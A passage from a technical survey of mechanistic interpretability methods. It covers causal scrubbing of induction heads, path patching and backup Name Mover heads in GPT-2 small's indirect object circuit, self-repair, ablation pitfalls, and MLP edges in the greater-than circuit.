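$$\mathrm{AUE}(H) = \mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,L\big(G_H(x_r, x_c),\, y_r\big) - L\big(G(x_r),\, y_r\big)\Big| ,$$

where $G_H$ is the model with the unimportant paths corrupted, $y_r$ is the true next token, and the average runs over pairs of texts. Because of the absolute value, a gain on one token cannot hide a loss on another. The *proportion explained* compares this with a baseline:

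$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{AUE}(H)}{\mathrm{AUE}(\text{baseline})} .$$

In the induction experiments, the baseline corrupts every path through heads 1.5 and 1.6, which amounts to assuming that the two heads don't matter. A hypothesis scores 0% if it does as well as this baseline, below 0% if it does worse, and 100% if it reproduces the model's loss on every token. The experiments used the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 texts that the model had not seen in training.

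### Results and refinements

When each claim was tested separately, with the other two inputs left clean, the value claim explained 64.1% of the effect, the query claim 48.7% and the key claim 53.3%. Together, the three claims explained 28.2%, so the textbook account misses most of what these two heads do. The separate shortfalls add up to 133.9 points, but the joint shortfall is 71.8, so the errors overlap.

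| Paths kept | Proportion explained, all three inputs |
|---|---|
| Embeddings for value and query, head 0.0 for key | 28.2% |
| Layer-0 heads added for all three inputs, reading one token each | 48.6% |
| Query and key extended to three tokens | 55.2% |
| Token at $j$ added to the key of head 1.5 | 73.5% |

Several layer-0 heads attend partly to the token they are writing at. Such a head adds a fixed linear transformation of that token's (normalised) embedding, which the induction heads could have learned to read along with the original embedding. Adding the eight paths that run from the token at $i$ through a layer-0 head to the query raised the query claim from 48.7% to 72.6%. Adding the matching paths for the value raised the value claim from 64.1% to 86.2%.

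For the key, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues let all eight layer-0 heads contribute, but the heads could read only the token at $j-1$. This raised the score only to 55.8%. Because the change both added heads and removed earlier tokens, they inferred that the earlier tokens had been useful.

Head 0.0 attends almost entirely to the previous token, but other heads, particularly 0.6, spread their attention over several recent tokens. Such a head would let the model match two or three tokens in a row before copying, which is stronger evidence of a real repetition than a single match. Extending the window to three tokens for both query and key raised the joint score from 52.5% to 59.5%. Three was the shortest window that did well.

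To find what was still missing, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fixed one text, sampled many others, and marked the tokens where the patched model's loss rose or fell. In an article about the musician Jon Batiste, loss tended to rise on tokens such as "Bat" and "Newport" when they had occurred earlier. Head 1.5 seems to raise the probability of tokens that have already occurred, whether or not the current token matches an earlier one, which they call *parroting*. Parroting requires the key at $j$ to contain the token at $j$ itself, which the induction account leaves out. Adding the paths from that token to the key of head 1.5, directly and through layer 0, gave a gain of 18.3 points, the largest since the first refinement.

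This last step explains head 1.5 better, but it doesn't improve the explanation of induction. The score measures the two heads' entire effect on the loss on ordinary text, so if they do anything besides induction, a hypothesis that covers only induction scores worse.

### The baseline figures

The published average change in loss with both induction heads corrupted is 0.702 in the text but 0.432 in a later table. The table also lists an unexplained effect of 0.244 for the three-token hypothesis. That hypothesis therefore explains 43.5% using the table's baseline or 65.2% using the text's, and neither matches the reported 55.2%. (The key claim also appears as both 53.3% and 53.5%, a negligible difference.) The ranking of the hypotheses stays the same if they all share one baseline, but the absolute percentages are uncertain by perhaps ten points.

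The same table reports results on subsets of the data. On a subset chosen so that induction helps, the three-token hypothesis has an unexplained effect of 0.219 against a baseline of 0.907, so it explains 75.9%. On tokens that had already occurred in the text, excluding the 200 most common, it explains 46.2%. The lower figure is consistent with parroting accounting for much of the unexplained effect.

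*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, an earlier set of experiments, shows how much the percentages depend on the tokens and the measure. It used a model of the same design, with the same three heads in the same roles, but scored only predictions that followed tokens for which induction generally beats simple word-pair statistics. It also compared average losses, so errors in opposite directions could cancel. The value claim recovered 90% of the loss, the query claim 51% and the key claim 79%, even though this key claim was stricter and let head 0.0 pass on only the previous token. All three together recovered 35%.

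Those experiments also show why the layer-0 heads matter so much to the query. Heads 0.2 and 0.5, and to some extent 0.1, attend to every earlier copy of the current token. A layer-0 head reads only embeddings, so attending to a copy has the same result as attending to the token itself. Replacing these three heads with versions that always attend to the current token, while keeping the three-token window, recovered 97% for the query and 86% for everything together.

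The previous-token head did not always attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, it attended from "ve" past the apostrophe to "I". Allowing for a few such cases raised the figure for the key from 91% to 94% and the total to 89%.

### A sufficient set can leave members out

The tests of the three claims and their refinements are all complement ablations, confined to the paths through the two induction heads, so they test whether a set of paths is sufficient. A high score does not mean that the set contains everything the heads use.

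Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate this with a behaviour decided by a majority vote among identical components. Any set containing a majority of the voters has an unexplained effect of zero, because the minority cannot change the result. The full set of voters also scores zero, but the method selects the smaller set. In a real network the voters might be correlated heuristics whose sum feeds a function that levels off, such as a sigmoid. A few strong heuristics are enough to reach the flat part, so adding the others barely improves the score.

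Single-edge tests also fail when three edges determine the answer by majority vote. Suppose all three vote for the right answer on the clean prompt and against it on the corrupted one. Cutting one edge in the clean run leaves two votes against one, so the answer stays right. Restoring one in the corrupted run leaves one vote against two, so the answer stays wrong. Each edge therefore scores zero for both necessity and sufficiency.

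Testing a pair does not reveal the omission either. Two voters alone produce the right answer, and removing those two from the full model flips it, so the pair passes both tests. The experimenter can detect the third voter only by damaging the circuit and the model in the same way. With one of the pair removed, the full model still has two voters and answers correctly, but the circuit has one and fails. Chen and colleagues trace this stricter standard, that circuit and model should agree under any knockout, to Wang and colleagues.

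For AND, OR and ADDER gates, Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest sets of edges that reproduce the behaviour on their own contain every AND edge, every ADDER edge and one edge of each OR gate. The smallest sets whose removal destroys the behaviour contain every OR edge, every ADDER edge and one edge of each AND gate.

Induction in GPT-2 small appears to have backup heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* measured how much better the model predicts a block of 128 random tokens the second time it appears, then froze groups of heads at their average output. Freezing the five heads that behave like induction heads removed 60.8% of the gain. Freezing a community of thirty heads that included those five removed 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups of the same size from the same layers. Freezing most of the other 25 heads individually had almost no effect.

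### Cutting the key edge

A necessity test of the key edge would start from the clean run and corrupt only what head 0.0 sends to the keys of heads 1.5 and 1.6. In the copied graph, this is the hypothesis that all paths except those matter, and its unexplained effect measures how much the corruption changes the behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues do not report this experiment. A large effect would mean that the induction heads cannot find the right position without head 0.0. A small effect would suggest that other senders, perhaps head 0.6, supply enough of the same information, and corrupting both edges together would then show whether head 0.6 does. The 53.3% for the key claim cannot distinguish these cases, because it shows only how well the keys work when head 0.0 is their only clean source.

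In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) ran a similar necessity test on larger language models, both pretrained and fine-tuned. The models had to copy a string of letters forwards or backwards. Forward copying can use the induction circuit, while backward copying can use a circuit in which an *anti-induction head* attends to the earlier copy of the current token and reads the record there of the preceding token. The same previous-token head can serve both circuits, supplying the key for the induction head and the value for the anti-induction head.

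To cut the key route, they ran the model twice:

1. In the first run, whenever a token attended to the one just before it in the input string, they replaced the value it read with zero. This stopped every head from passing information from a token to its successor. They saved the resulting keys and values.
2. In the second run, they inserted the saved keys only where a token in the copied string looked back at the letter it should copy next. All other attention used its normal keys, and all values stayed clean.

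Forward copying collapsed and backward copying barely changed. Inserting the saved values at the positions that backward copying reads made backward copying collapse and barely changed forward copying. In the fine-tuned models, cutting the relevant route reduced accuracy to zero, and cutting the other had no effect. Ablating the previous-token heads would probably damage both directions, so it could not separate the two routes.

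The result supports the key route in models far larger than the two-layer one, but the cut covers a whole group of edges, from every head that passes information to the next token to the keys of every later head. A single previous-token head might therefore still be unnecessary. The saved keys also include anything that intermediate MLPs computed from that information.

Studies that ablate whole previous-token heads are consistent with this account but provide less evidence about individual edges. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed eight or nine such heads from each of three models. Accuracy on repeated random sequences fell from 4.05% to zero in Pythia 1B and from 1.00% to zero in OLMo 1B, while removing matched random heads caused no drop. In OLMoE, accuracy fell from 4.80% to 0.30%, but removing matched random heads also lowered it to 1.30%. With baselines this low, the experiment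 shows little beyond a general dependence on previous-token heads.

*Induction in Both Directions* (Catruna and Radoi, 2026) provides better evidence for the longer matches. The paper trains small attention-only diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens and can use the text on both sides of a gap. It measures induction as the gain in log-probability from repetition, in nats (the natural-log counterpart of bits). In three two-layer models with initial scores of 3.5 to 3.9 nats, ablating the main previous-token head lowered the score by 2.1 to 2.5 nats, while ablating a head that attends two tokens away lowered it by 0.4 to 0.7. When only part of the context matched, the score was 0.03 with no matching neighbour, 2.28 with one on each side and 4.29 with two on each side. Further matches added almost nothing.

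The diffusion models also depart from the standard wiring. The token at the gap is hidden, so its embedding cannot serve as the query, and a layer-0 head has to supply both the query and the key. Consistent with this, the largest term in the decomposition of the induction heads' attention scores pairs a head's layer-0 pathway with itself. Ablating that layer-0 head therefore removes the query and the key at once, and only an edge test could measure how much each contributes.

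MLPs can also change the route from the previous-token head to the induction head's key. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer models with MLPs on sequences from random Markov chains, in which each of ten states determines the odds of the next. They then cut edges one at a time, replacing what each edge carried with its average over the batch, and measured how much the model's prediction changed. When the training data contained enough different chains, the models learned a form of induction in which the first attention layer attended to the previous state and the second attended to states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. The second layer's queries, keys and values came mainly through the first MLP, although induction does not require an MLP. The connection from the previous-token head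 to the induction head's key, which was direct in the attention-only model, therefore ran mainly through an MLP. With small changes, the circuits they traced also kept much of the models' performance when run alone.

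## Indirect object identification: S-Inhibition heads to Name Mover heads

The best-studied connection in GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit feeds into a query, whereas the induction connection feeds into a key. Wang and colleagues found it by working backwards, from the heads that write directly to the logits to the heads that feed those heads, and so on until they had 26 heads in seven classes. At each step they used path patching, which isolates a route by freezing the heads around it instead of copying the graph.

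### The heads of the circuit

The table gives the heads' positions for the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". As before, 9.6 means layer 9, head 6.

| Class | Heads | Writes at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | the token after the first "John" | the first "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | the second "John" | the first "John" |
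| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | the second "John" | the token after the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the last token | the second "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the last token | "Mary" |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | the last token | "Mary" |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | the last token | varies |

At the second "John", the Duplicate Token and Induction heads write information that the name occurred earlier and where. The S-Inhibition heads (S stands for subject, here "John") copy this information to the last token. The Name Mover heads use it in their queries, so they attend more to "Mary" than to "John" and copy "Mary" to the output. The Negative Name Mover heads also attend to the names but lower their logits. Run on its own, this circuit reaches 87% of the full model's logit difference.

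### Four forward passes

Each test has one sender, which is a head, and one or more receivers. A receiver is the query, key or value input of a head, or the final residual stream. To test whether head 8.6 affects the query of head 9.9, the experimenter runs the model four times:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, which has three unrelated names, and save every head's output.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and save every head's output.
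3. Run it on the clean prompt again, giving 8.6 its output from pass 1 and holding every other head at its output from pass 2. The MLPs and normalisation layers recompute. When the run reaches 9.9, compute its query from the edited residual stream and save it.
4. Run it on the clean prompt once more, replacing only 9.9's query with the saved one. Everything else computes normally. The change in logit difference from pass 2 measures the connection.

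Freezing heads in pass 3 isolates the direct connection. Head 7.9, for example, could affect 9.9 directly or by changing what 8.6 writes. If 8.6 were recomputed, the saved query would reflect both routes. The MLPs are recomputed, so routes that pass only through them count as part of the direct connection.

Pass 3 cannot provide the final measurement because it also freezes 9.9 and every head after it. Pass 4 restores the sender's clean output for the other components that read it. It is also the only pass in which later heads and MLPs can respond to the change in 9.9.

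A single test can cover several receivers. Wang and colleagues saved the queries of all three Name Movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) and inserted them together. Head 10.0 comes after the other two, but they were frozen in the pass that produced its saved query, so pass 4 omits any change they would have caused in that query.

Researchers still use the method on newer models. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) works back through four groups of heads in a task about objects in boxes. It finds middle-layer heads that send the target's position to a later group, much as the S-Inhibition heads do. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a shorter procedure, which corrupts one head in a clean run, saves the resulting activation of a second head, and patches that activation into another clean run. Unless the experimenter freezes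 the heads between the two, the saved activation includes effects through every indirect route, and the score measures the first head's total influence on the second.

### The edge into the Name Movers' queries

Wang and colleagues first used the final residual stream as the receiver. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, and patching head 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 had an average attention of 0.59 to the right name. To check that these three heads copy names, Wang and colleagues passed the representation of a name through each head's value and output matrices. The name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

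The next step in explaining why these heads select "Mary" was to examine their queries. The values appeared only to copy names. The keys at "Mary" and the first "John" contain information only from those tokens and earlier ones, so they cannot reflect the later repetition of "John". The query can, because it is computed at the last token, after the repetition.

Wang and colleagues used path patching into the Name Mover heads' queries and identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, each of which lowered the logit difference when patched. When they patched all four at once, the Name Movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John".

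The attention formula shows how a query edge has this effect. Ignoring changes in the normalisation, the query is a sum of one term per sender, so

$$\log\frac{A_{\text{Mary}}}{A_{\text{John}}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{u} (W_Q z_u)\cdot(k_{\text{Mary}}-k_{\text{John}}).$$

Each sender adds its own amount to the log of the attention ratio. A sender that adds 1 multiplies the ratio by about 2.7, whatever the others add.

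Attention heads are informative receivers because changing a head's query shifts its attention pattern, while changing its values does not. The pattern therefore provides a second measurement besides the logit difference. Ablating a Name Mover removes its query, keys and values together, so it cannot show which of them carried the information.

In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) measured how much each head depends on its query, key and value. They ran each head with all eight combinations of clean and corrupted inputs, then averaged each input's marginal contribution over the possible orders of restoring them. Name Movers depended mainly on their queries, as Wang and colleagues found. S-Inhibition heads depended mainly on their keys, whereas Wang and colleagues found that the values mattered most. The two studies measure different things. Saurez and colleagues score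 how far a head's output points towards the right answer, which is a poor measure for S-Inhibition heads because they steer other heads. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces which upstream signals cause a head to attend from one token to another in individual cases, separately for the query and the key.

### What the S-Inhibition heads transmit

The S-Inhibition heads could steer the Name Movers away from the name "John" or away from the position where "John" first occurred. To distinguish these possibilities, Wang and colleagues built prompts that change the name, the position or both, and patched the S-Inhibition heads' outputs on these prompts into the original run.

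| Position signal | Name signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| original | original | 3.55 |
| original | random name | 2.45 |
| original | inverted | 1.77 |
| inverted | original | −0.99 |
| inverted | random name | −1.96 |
| inverted | inverted | −3.16 |

The results closely fit $2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{name}}$, where each signal is 1 if original and −1 if inverted, and a random name is 0. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the name signal. It probably encodes the distance between the two Johns, since adding text before both left the logit difference at 3.57. These patches changed the heads' outputs for every later component that uses them, so the table describes what the heads write, and the Name Movers' queries may use only part of it.

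In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) examined what one query edge carries. They decomposed a GPT-2 head's weights to express its output as a sum of 64 one-dimensional channels. For each S-Inhibition head, one or two channels accounted for most of the effect on head 9.9. Deleting the strongest channel usually lowered 9.9's preference for "Mary" over the first "John" by 7–14%, though deleting one in head 7.3 alone had little effect. By replacing the output of head 8.10 with a fixed multiple of one channel, they could make 9.9 avoid either the first or the second name, regardless of which was correct. An edge test replaces a sender's entire contribution of 768 numbers, but the receiver may depend on very few directions within it.

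The mechanism suggests that repeating "Mary" as well should confuse the model. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" cut the logit difference to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. An extra "John" sentence had no such effect. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that on prompts with both names repeated, head 8.6 attends more to the second "John" when the circuit runs alone than in the full model. Removing the rest of the network can therefore change the signal an edge carries.

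### Further back, through values and keys

Wang and colleagues next used the S-Inhibition heads as receivers. No head had a significant effect through their queries. Through their values, two Duplicate Token heads and two Induction heads had clear effects. Through their keys, heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 helped the right answer, while Duplicate Token heads 0.1 and 3.0 had the opposite of their effect through the values. These two opposing effects would partly cancel if the keys and values were patched together.

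The Induction heads depend on Previous Token heads 2.2 and 4.11 through their keys, as in the two-layer model. Here, though, their output gives the S-Inhibition heads the position of the first "John" rather than mainly predicting the next token. When Wang and colleagues patched in Duplicate Token and Induction outputs with altered positions, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as when they patched the S-Inhibition heads. Patching in outputs for a different name in the same position caused less than 8% of that drop.

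More recent measurements support this ordering. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated all 36 pairs of one S-Inhibition head and one Duplicate Token, Induction or Previous Token head. In every pair, ablating one head reduced the effect of ablating the other. This is expected when one head works through the other, because ablating either one already disrupts the path they share.

### Knocking out the Name Movers

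Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three Name Mover heads with their averages over prompts with unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, much less than expected if these heads produce the answer.

They then repeated the path patching to the logits in the damaged model. Other heads had taken over, and the paper calls the eight with the largest effects Backup Name Movers. Four of these behave like ordinary Name Movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two favour "John". The cutoff was an effect of 2%, which the paper describes as arbitrary.

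Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the takeover directly in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three Name Movers lowered the logit difference by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs during the ablation lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. The backups' reaction therefore hid a loss twice as large as the drop in the simple knockout.

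McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, traced part of the takeover to edges from the Name Movers to the queries of later heads. Head 10.7 attends to earlier tokens that the model is already predicting and lowers their logits. Once the Name Movers have written "Mary", the negative heads attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. Without the Name Movers, they suppress it less. This reduction accounted for 39% of the compensation.

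The backups attend less to a name when the Name Movers are copying it than when the Name Movers are not. To find out what the backups respond to, McDougall and colleagues edited the change that the ablation caused in the backups' queries. Removing the part of that change that points towards the output "Mary" made little difference to most backups, so they seem to respond to some other part of what the Name Movers write.

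An ablation effect is therefore the component's own contribution minus whatever later components recover. The three Name Movers look unimportant because later components recover nearly all of their contribution. The same problem arises when Wang and colleagues' circuit runs by itself. Removing the three Name Movers leaves a logit difference of 2.11, while removing the four S-Inhibition heads leaves 0.24. This gap probably arises because the backups can replace the Name Movers but, like them, need the S-Inhibition signal, and not because the heads that steer the copying matter far more than the heads that copy.

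Wang and colleagues suggested that models learn backups because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. Dropout is probably not the whole explanation, since McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models trained without it.

Compensation also occurs on ordinary text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced single heads' outputs with outputs from unrelated text in several model families. They defined *self-repair* as the gap between the change in the right token's logit and the change in the head's direct contribution to that logit. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

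Some of this repair happens without a backup component. Ablating a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything else. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this recovers around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the number as a rough guide. Another part comes from individual MLP neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output and stop doing so when the head is ablated. Anecdotally, previous-token and induction heads did not seem to have this kind of repair.

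### Which compensation an edge test blocks

The four-pass test avoids some of these problems. The table compares it with ablating the sender, for the connection from head 8.6 to the Name Movers' queries.

| Source of compensation | Ablating 8.6 | Four-pass test |
|---|---|---|
| Heads between sender and receiver | can react | frozen in pass 3 |
| Other readers of 8.6, such as backups | lose its signal and can react | keep its clean signal |
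| Other S-Inhibition heads | still send their signal | still send their signal |
| Attention inside the receiver | redistributes | redistributes |
| Heads and MLPs after the receiver | can react | can react in pass 4 |
| Final normalisation | rescales | rescales |

An edge test can show less damage than an ablation because it keeps the sender's other readers clean. After the cut, the backups still receive the S-Inhibition signal, so they can copy "Mary" if the Name Movers fail to. The Negative Name Movers can also reduce the damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that without head 8.6, the harm from 10.7 fell from 1.25 to 0.62 and the harm from 11.10 fell from 0.83 to 0.41. If these heads respond mainly to what the Name Movers write, as McDougall and colleagues argue, their harm would also fall in pass 4.

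Whichever edge is tested, the receiver can compensate internally for the change. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes a case in which several tokens have similar values. Lowering a head's attention score for one of them shifts attention weight to the others, so the output barely changes. The gradient with respect to that score is therefore close to zero, even if the head's output matters a great deal.

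The experimenter can block the later reactions by freezing every component after the receiver in pass 4, including the final normalisation scale. The result then measures what the receiver itself writes to the logits. If those components are left free, the result measures how much the model's behaviour depends on the connection. The two results can differ as much as the Name Movers' direct contribution differs from their 5% knockout effect, so researchers who report an edge's necessity should specify which one they measured.

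### Searching for backups

Since backups do little in the intact model, a search that tests heads one at a time will tend to miss them. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, starts from a set of heads $S$ that the analyst already knows. It measures how much the effect of ablating each other head $u$ grows once $S$ is gone:

$$\text{growth}_u = E(u \text{ removed after } S) - E(u \text{ removed from the intact model}),$$

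where $E$ is the size of the change in the model's output distribution. A head that matters equally in both cases scores zero, however important it is. Scoring a head takes two runs.

They tested whether the score ranks the eight documented backups above the other heads, given the three Name Movers as $S$. Their measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ablating heads one at a time and 0.665 for the best method that uses only the intact model. It scored 0.983 with the normalisation scale frozen, so rescaling does not explain the result.

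The improvement depends on which heads $S$ contains. Gong and colleagues picked 16 other sets of three heads that did about as much damage to the task, but these recovered the backups at only 0.40. Holding the method's top eight heads at their original outputs after removing the Name Movers reduced the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented eight.

Wang and colleagues' procedure supplied the labels, so the AUC partly measures agreement with that procedure. Ranking heads by the change in their direct contribution to the two names' logits is close to the same procedure, and it scored 0.971. On other sets of heads and another task, the score agreed with independently measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method identifies which heads take over but not which edges trigger them, so finding those edges still requires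 an edge test.

Even the documented backups differ in whether their effect depends on the Name Movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the Name Movers raised the effect of head 10.2 from 0.05 to 0.31 and turned 11.2 from harmful (−0.36) to helpful (0.24). The effect of three other backups does not depend on the Name Movers, so they are closer to weaker Name Movers that are always active.

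### Other pitfalls of ablating a head

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a simpler source of error in existing code. GPT-2 joins the outputs of a layer's 12 heads, 64 numbers each, and multiplies them by one output matrix. The code set 64 numbers to zero after this multiplication, when each number already combined contributions from all 12 heads. The correct version sets one head's 64 numbers to zero before the multiplication. On a copying task, the two versions' scores for the 144 heads had a correlation of 0.057, and their top five heads did not overlap. Edge tests carry the same risk, since they need each sender's separate contribution after the output matrix.

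Accuracy can also hide an effect. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying task right and none of a set of arithmetic problems. When accuracy is near 100%, a head can lose much of its effect without changing the top answer, and when accuracy is zero, it cannot fall further. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer, which can change in both cases.

With the corrected code, ablating any of the top five heads (0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0) worsened performance by an average of 0.412 nats on new examples, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. Although the task was a form of induction, the five did not include either of the main Induction heads in the indirect object circuit, 5.5 and 6.9. The evidence also did not show that the five were specific to copying, because their extra effect on copying compared with arithmetic had a p-value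 of 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger run. Four of them are in the first two layers, where a head can feed nearly every later component, so ablating one may disrupt many computations.

Results can also differ depending on the value that replaces the output. In an informal experiment, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, which has 24 layers, had to name the fruit missing from a list. The missing fruit was mango in the clean prompt and orange in the corrupted one. The logit of mango minus the logit of orange was 9.35 on the clean prompt and −10.72 on the corrupted one. Patching the clean output of layer 12's attention into the corrupted run recovered about 16 points, or 80% of the gap. Setting the same output to zero in the clean run reduced the logit difference by only 0.7, or 7%.

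Most of the gap between sufficiency and necessity comes from comparing a patch with a deletion, though other layers may also make up for some of the loss. Setting the layer's output to zero in the corrupted run moved the score from −10.72 to 0.08, so the layer contributed about 10.8 towards orange on the corrupted prompt, compared with about 0.7 towards mango on the clean one. Patching replaces one contribution with the other, which alone would move the score by about 11.5 of the 16 points. Measuring how much other layers compensate would require putting the corrupted output into the clean run. These numbers come from a single pair of prompts, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

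## When the receiver is an MLP: the greater-than circuit

Every receiver in the indirect object circuit is either an attention head or the final output. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact in their main experiments. In their preliminary checks, knocking out any single MLP after the first did not stop the model from doing the task, but knocking out all of them did. The MLPs therefore contribute to the task, but tests on heads cannot locate the contribution. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) traces a behaviour of GPT-2 small in which the main receivers are MLPs.

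### Predicting a later year

Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a two-digit number above 32. Hanna and colleagues generated 10,000 such prompts from 120 nouns, with centuries from 11 to 17 and start years from 02 to 98. GPT-2 splits most of these years into two tokens, such as "17" and "32", but keeps frequent years such as 1700 as a single token, so the researchers excluded those frequent years.

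Many answers are correct, so no single pair of logits captures the task. If $Y$ is the start year's last two digits and $p_y$ the probability of the answer $y$, the main score is the *probability difference*:

$$\sum_{y>Y} p_y \;-\; \sum_{y\le Y} p_y .$$

The probability difference ranges from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averages 81.7%. A model that always predicted "99" would get a perfect score, so Hanna and colleagues also measured *cutoff sharpness*, $p_{Y+1}-p_{Y-1}$, which is near zero for such a model. GPT-2 small averages 6.0%.

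The corrupted prompt replaces the start year's last two digits with 01. A component that reads 01 raises every year after 01, including the wrong answers 02 to 32 when the original start year ends in 32. The corruption therefore pushes the model towards wrong answers as well as removing information, so the score can fall below zero.

### Testing edges into MLPs 8 to 11

Hanna and colleagues tested whether chosen paths were necessary by corrupting them in an otherwise clean run and recording the fall in probability difference on 490 prompts. They started at the logits and worked backwards.

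They first corrupted each component's direct edge to the logits at the last token. MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11 and head 9.1 had the largest effects. They then treated the MLPs as receivers, starting with MLP 11. Its output goes only to the logits, so they tested each sender C by corrupting the single path C→MLP 11→logits.

MLP 10 feeds both the logits and MLP 11, so for each sender C the researchers corrupted two paths, C→MLP 10→logits and C→MLP 10→MLP 11→logits. Cutting the edge C→MLP 10 while freezing the layer 11 heads, which also read MLP 10, gives the same result. The test therefore measures only the effect the edge has through MLP 10's direct path to the logits and its paths through later MLPs, which may differ from the edge's full effect. The number of such paths to corrupt doubles with each earlier MLP, to four for MLP 9 and eight for MLP 8.

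| Receiver | Senders with the largest effects |
|---|---|
| Logits | MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11, head 9.1 |
| MLP 11 | MLPs 8, 9 and 10 |
| MLP 10 | MLPs 8 and 9 |
| MLP 9 | MLP 8, head 9.1 |
| MLP 8 | heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11 |

An MLP cannot move information between tokens, so heads have to bring the start year to the last token. The heads in the table attend from the last token to the start year. Multiplying their outputs by the unembedding matrix shows that they raise the logit of the start year more than any other token's. The same analysis shows that MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years after the start year, and MLP 11 raises those of roughly the first 50 years after it.

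MLP 8 does not raise later years in this way. To see how it contributes, Hanna and colleagues separately corrupted its edge to the logits and its routes through the later MLPs. They did the same for MLPs 9 and 10.

| Sender | Fall in score, edge to the logits corrupted | Fall in score, routes through later MLPs corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

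MLP 8 therefore works mainly through the other MLPs, and MLP 10 mainly through the logits. Ablating either MLP as a whole would combine the effects in the two columns. The six figures add up to 185% even without MLP 11, so they are not shares of a total. They can exceed 100% together because the score can fall by more than 100%, and because what MLP 8 sends through MLP 10 is counted again in MLP 10's own edge to the logits.

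### Testing the whole circuit

Hanna and colleagues next ran nearly the whole model on the 01 prompts and supplied the clean prompt only along the circuit's edges. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. The reverse test corrupted the circuit and left the rest clean. The difference was then −36.6%, so the components outside the circuit cannot do the task by themselves.

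Tests of the heads' queries, keys and values extended the circuit back to the input. Corrupting the values destroyed performance, while corrupting the queries and keys lowered it by 15%. The values depend mostly on MLPs 0 to 3 and heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, at the position of the start year. Adding these components and corrupting everything else that feeds the heads' keys and values gave a score of 71.5%.

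The circuit also works on some other prompts. With only its edges clean, the model kept 98.8% of its performance on "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" and 88.9% on a similar sentence about price ranges. On a rising list of years it kept 67.8%, or 90.3% after Hanna and colleagues added MLP 7 and two more heads. The same circuit leads GPT-2 small to wrongly predict a later year on "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17".

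Other searches disagree about which parts matter most. *Beyond Patching* places the computation in GPT-2 small in two attention heads. In Pythia-160M, another small model, it finds five heads and a group of MLPs that also serves subject–verb agreement. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues got a similar result for GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which the model tends to complete with a somewhat larger number. Keeping only heads 8.8 and 9.1 clean recovered 72.8% of the performance, and keeping eight heads recovered 98.0%. Heads 8.8 and 9.1 are both in Hanna and colleagues' circuit, but this experiment counted every MLP as important from the start, so it cannot show that the MLPs are dispensable. The 56% fall from corrupting a single edge, MLP 10 to the logits, is strong evidence that the MLPs are needed.

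The exact set of edges is less certain. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) repeated an automated search on this task while varying all of its settings. Of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one of the resulting circuits, 94 in at least 30% of them and only 7 in more than 80%.

### No attention pattern to inspect

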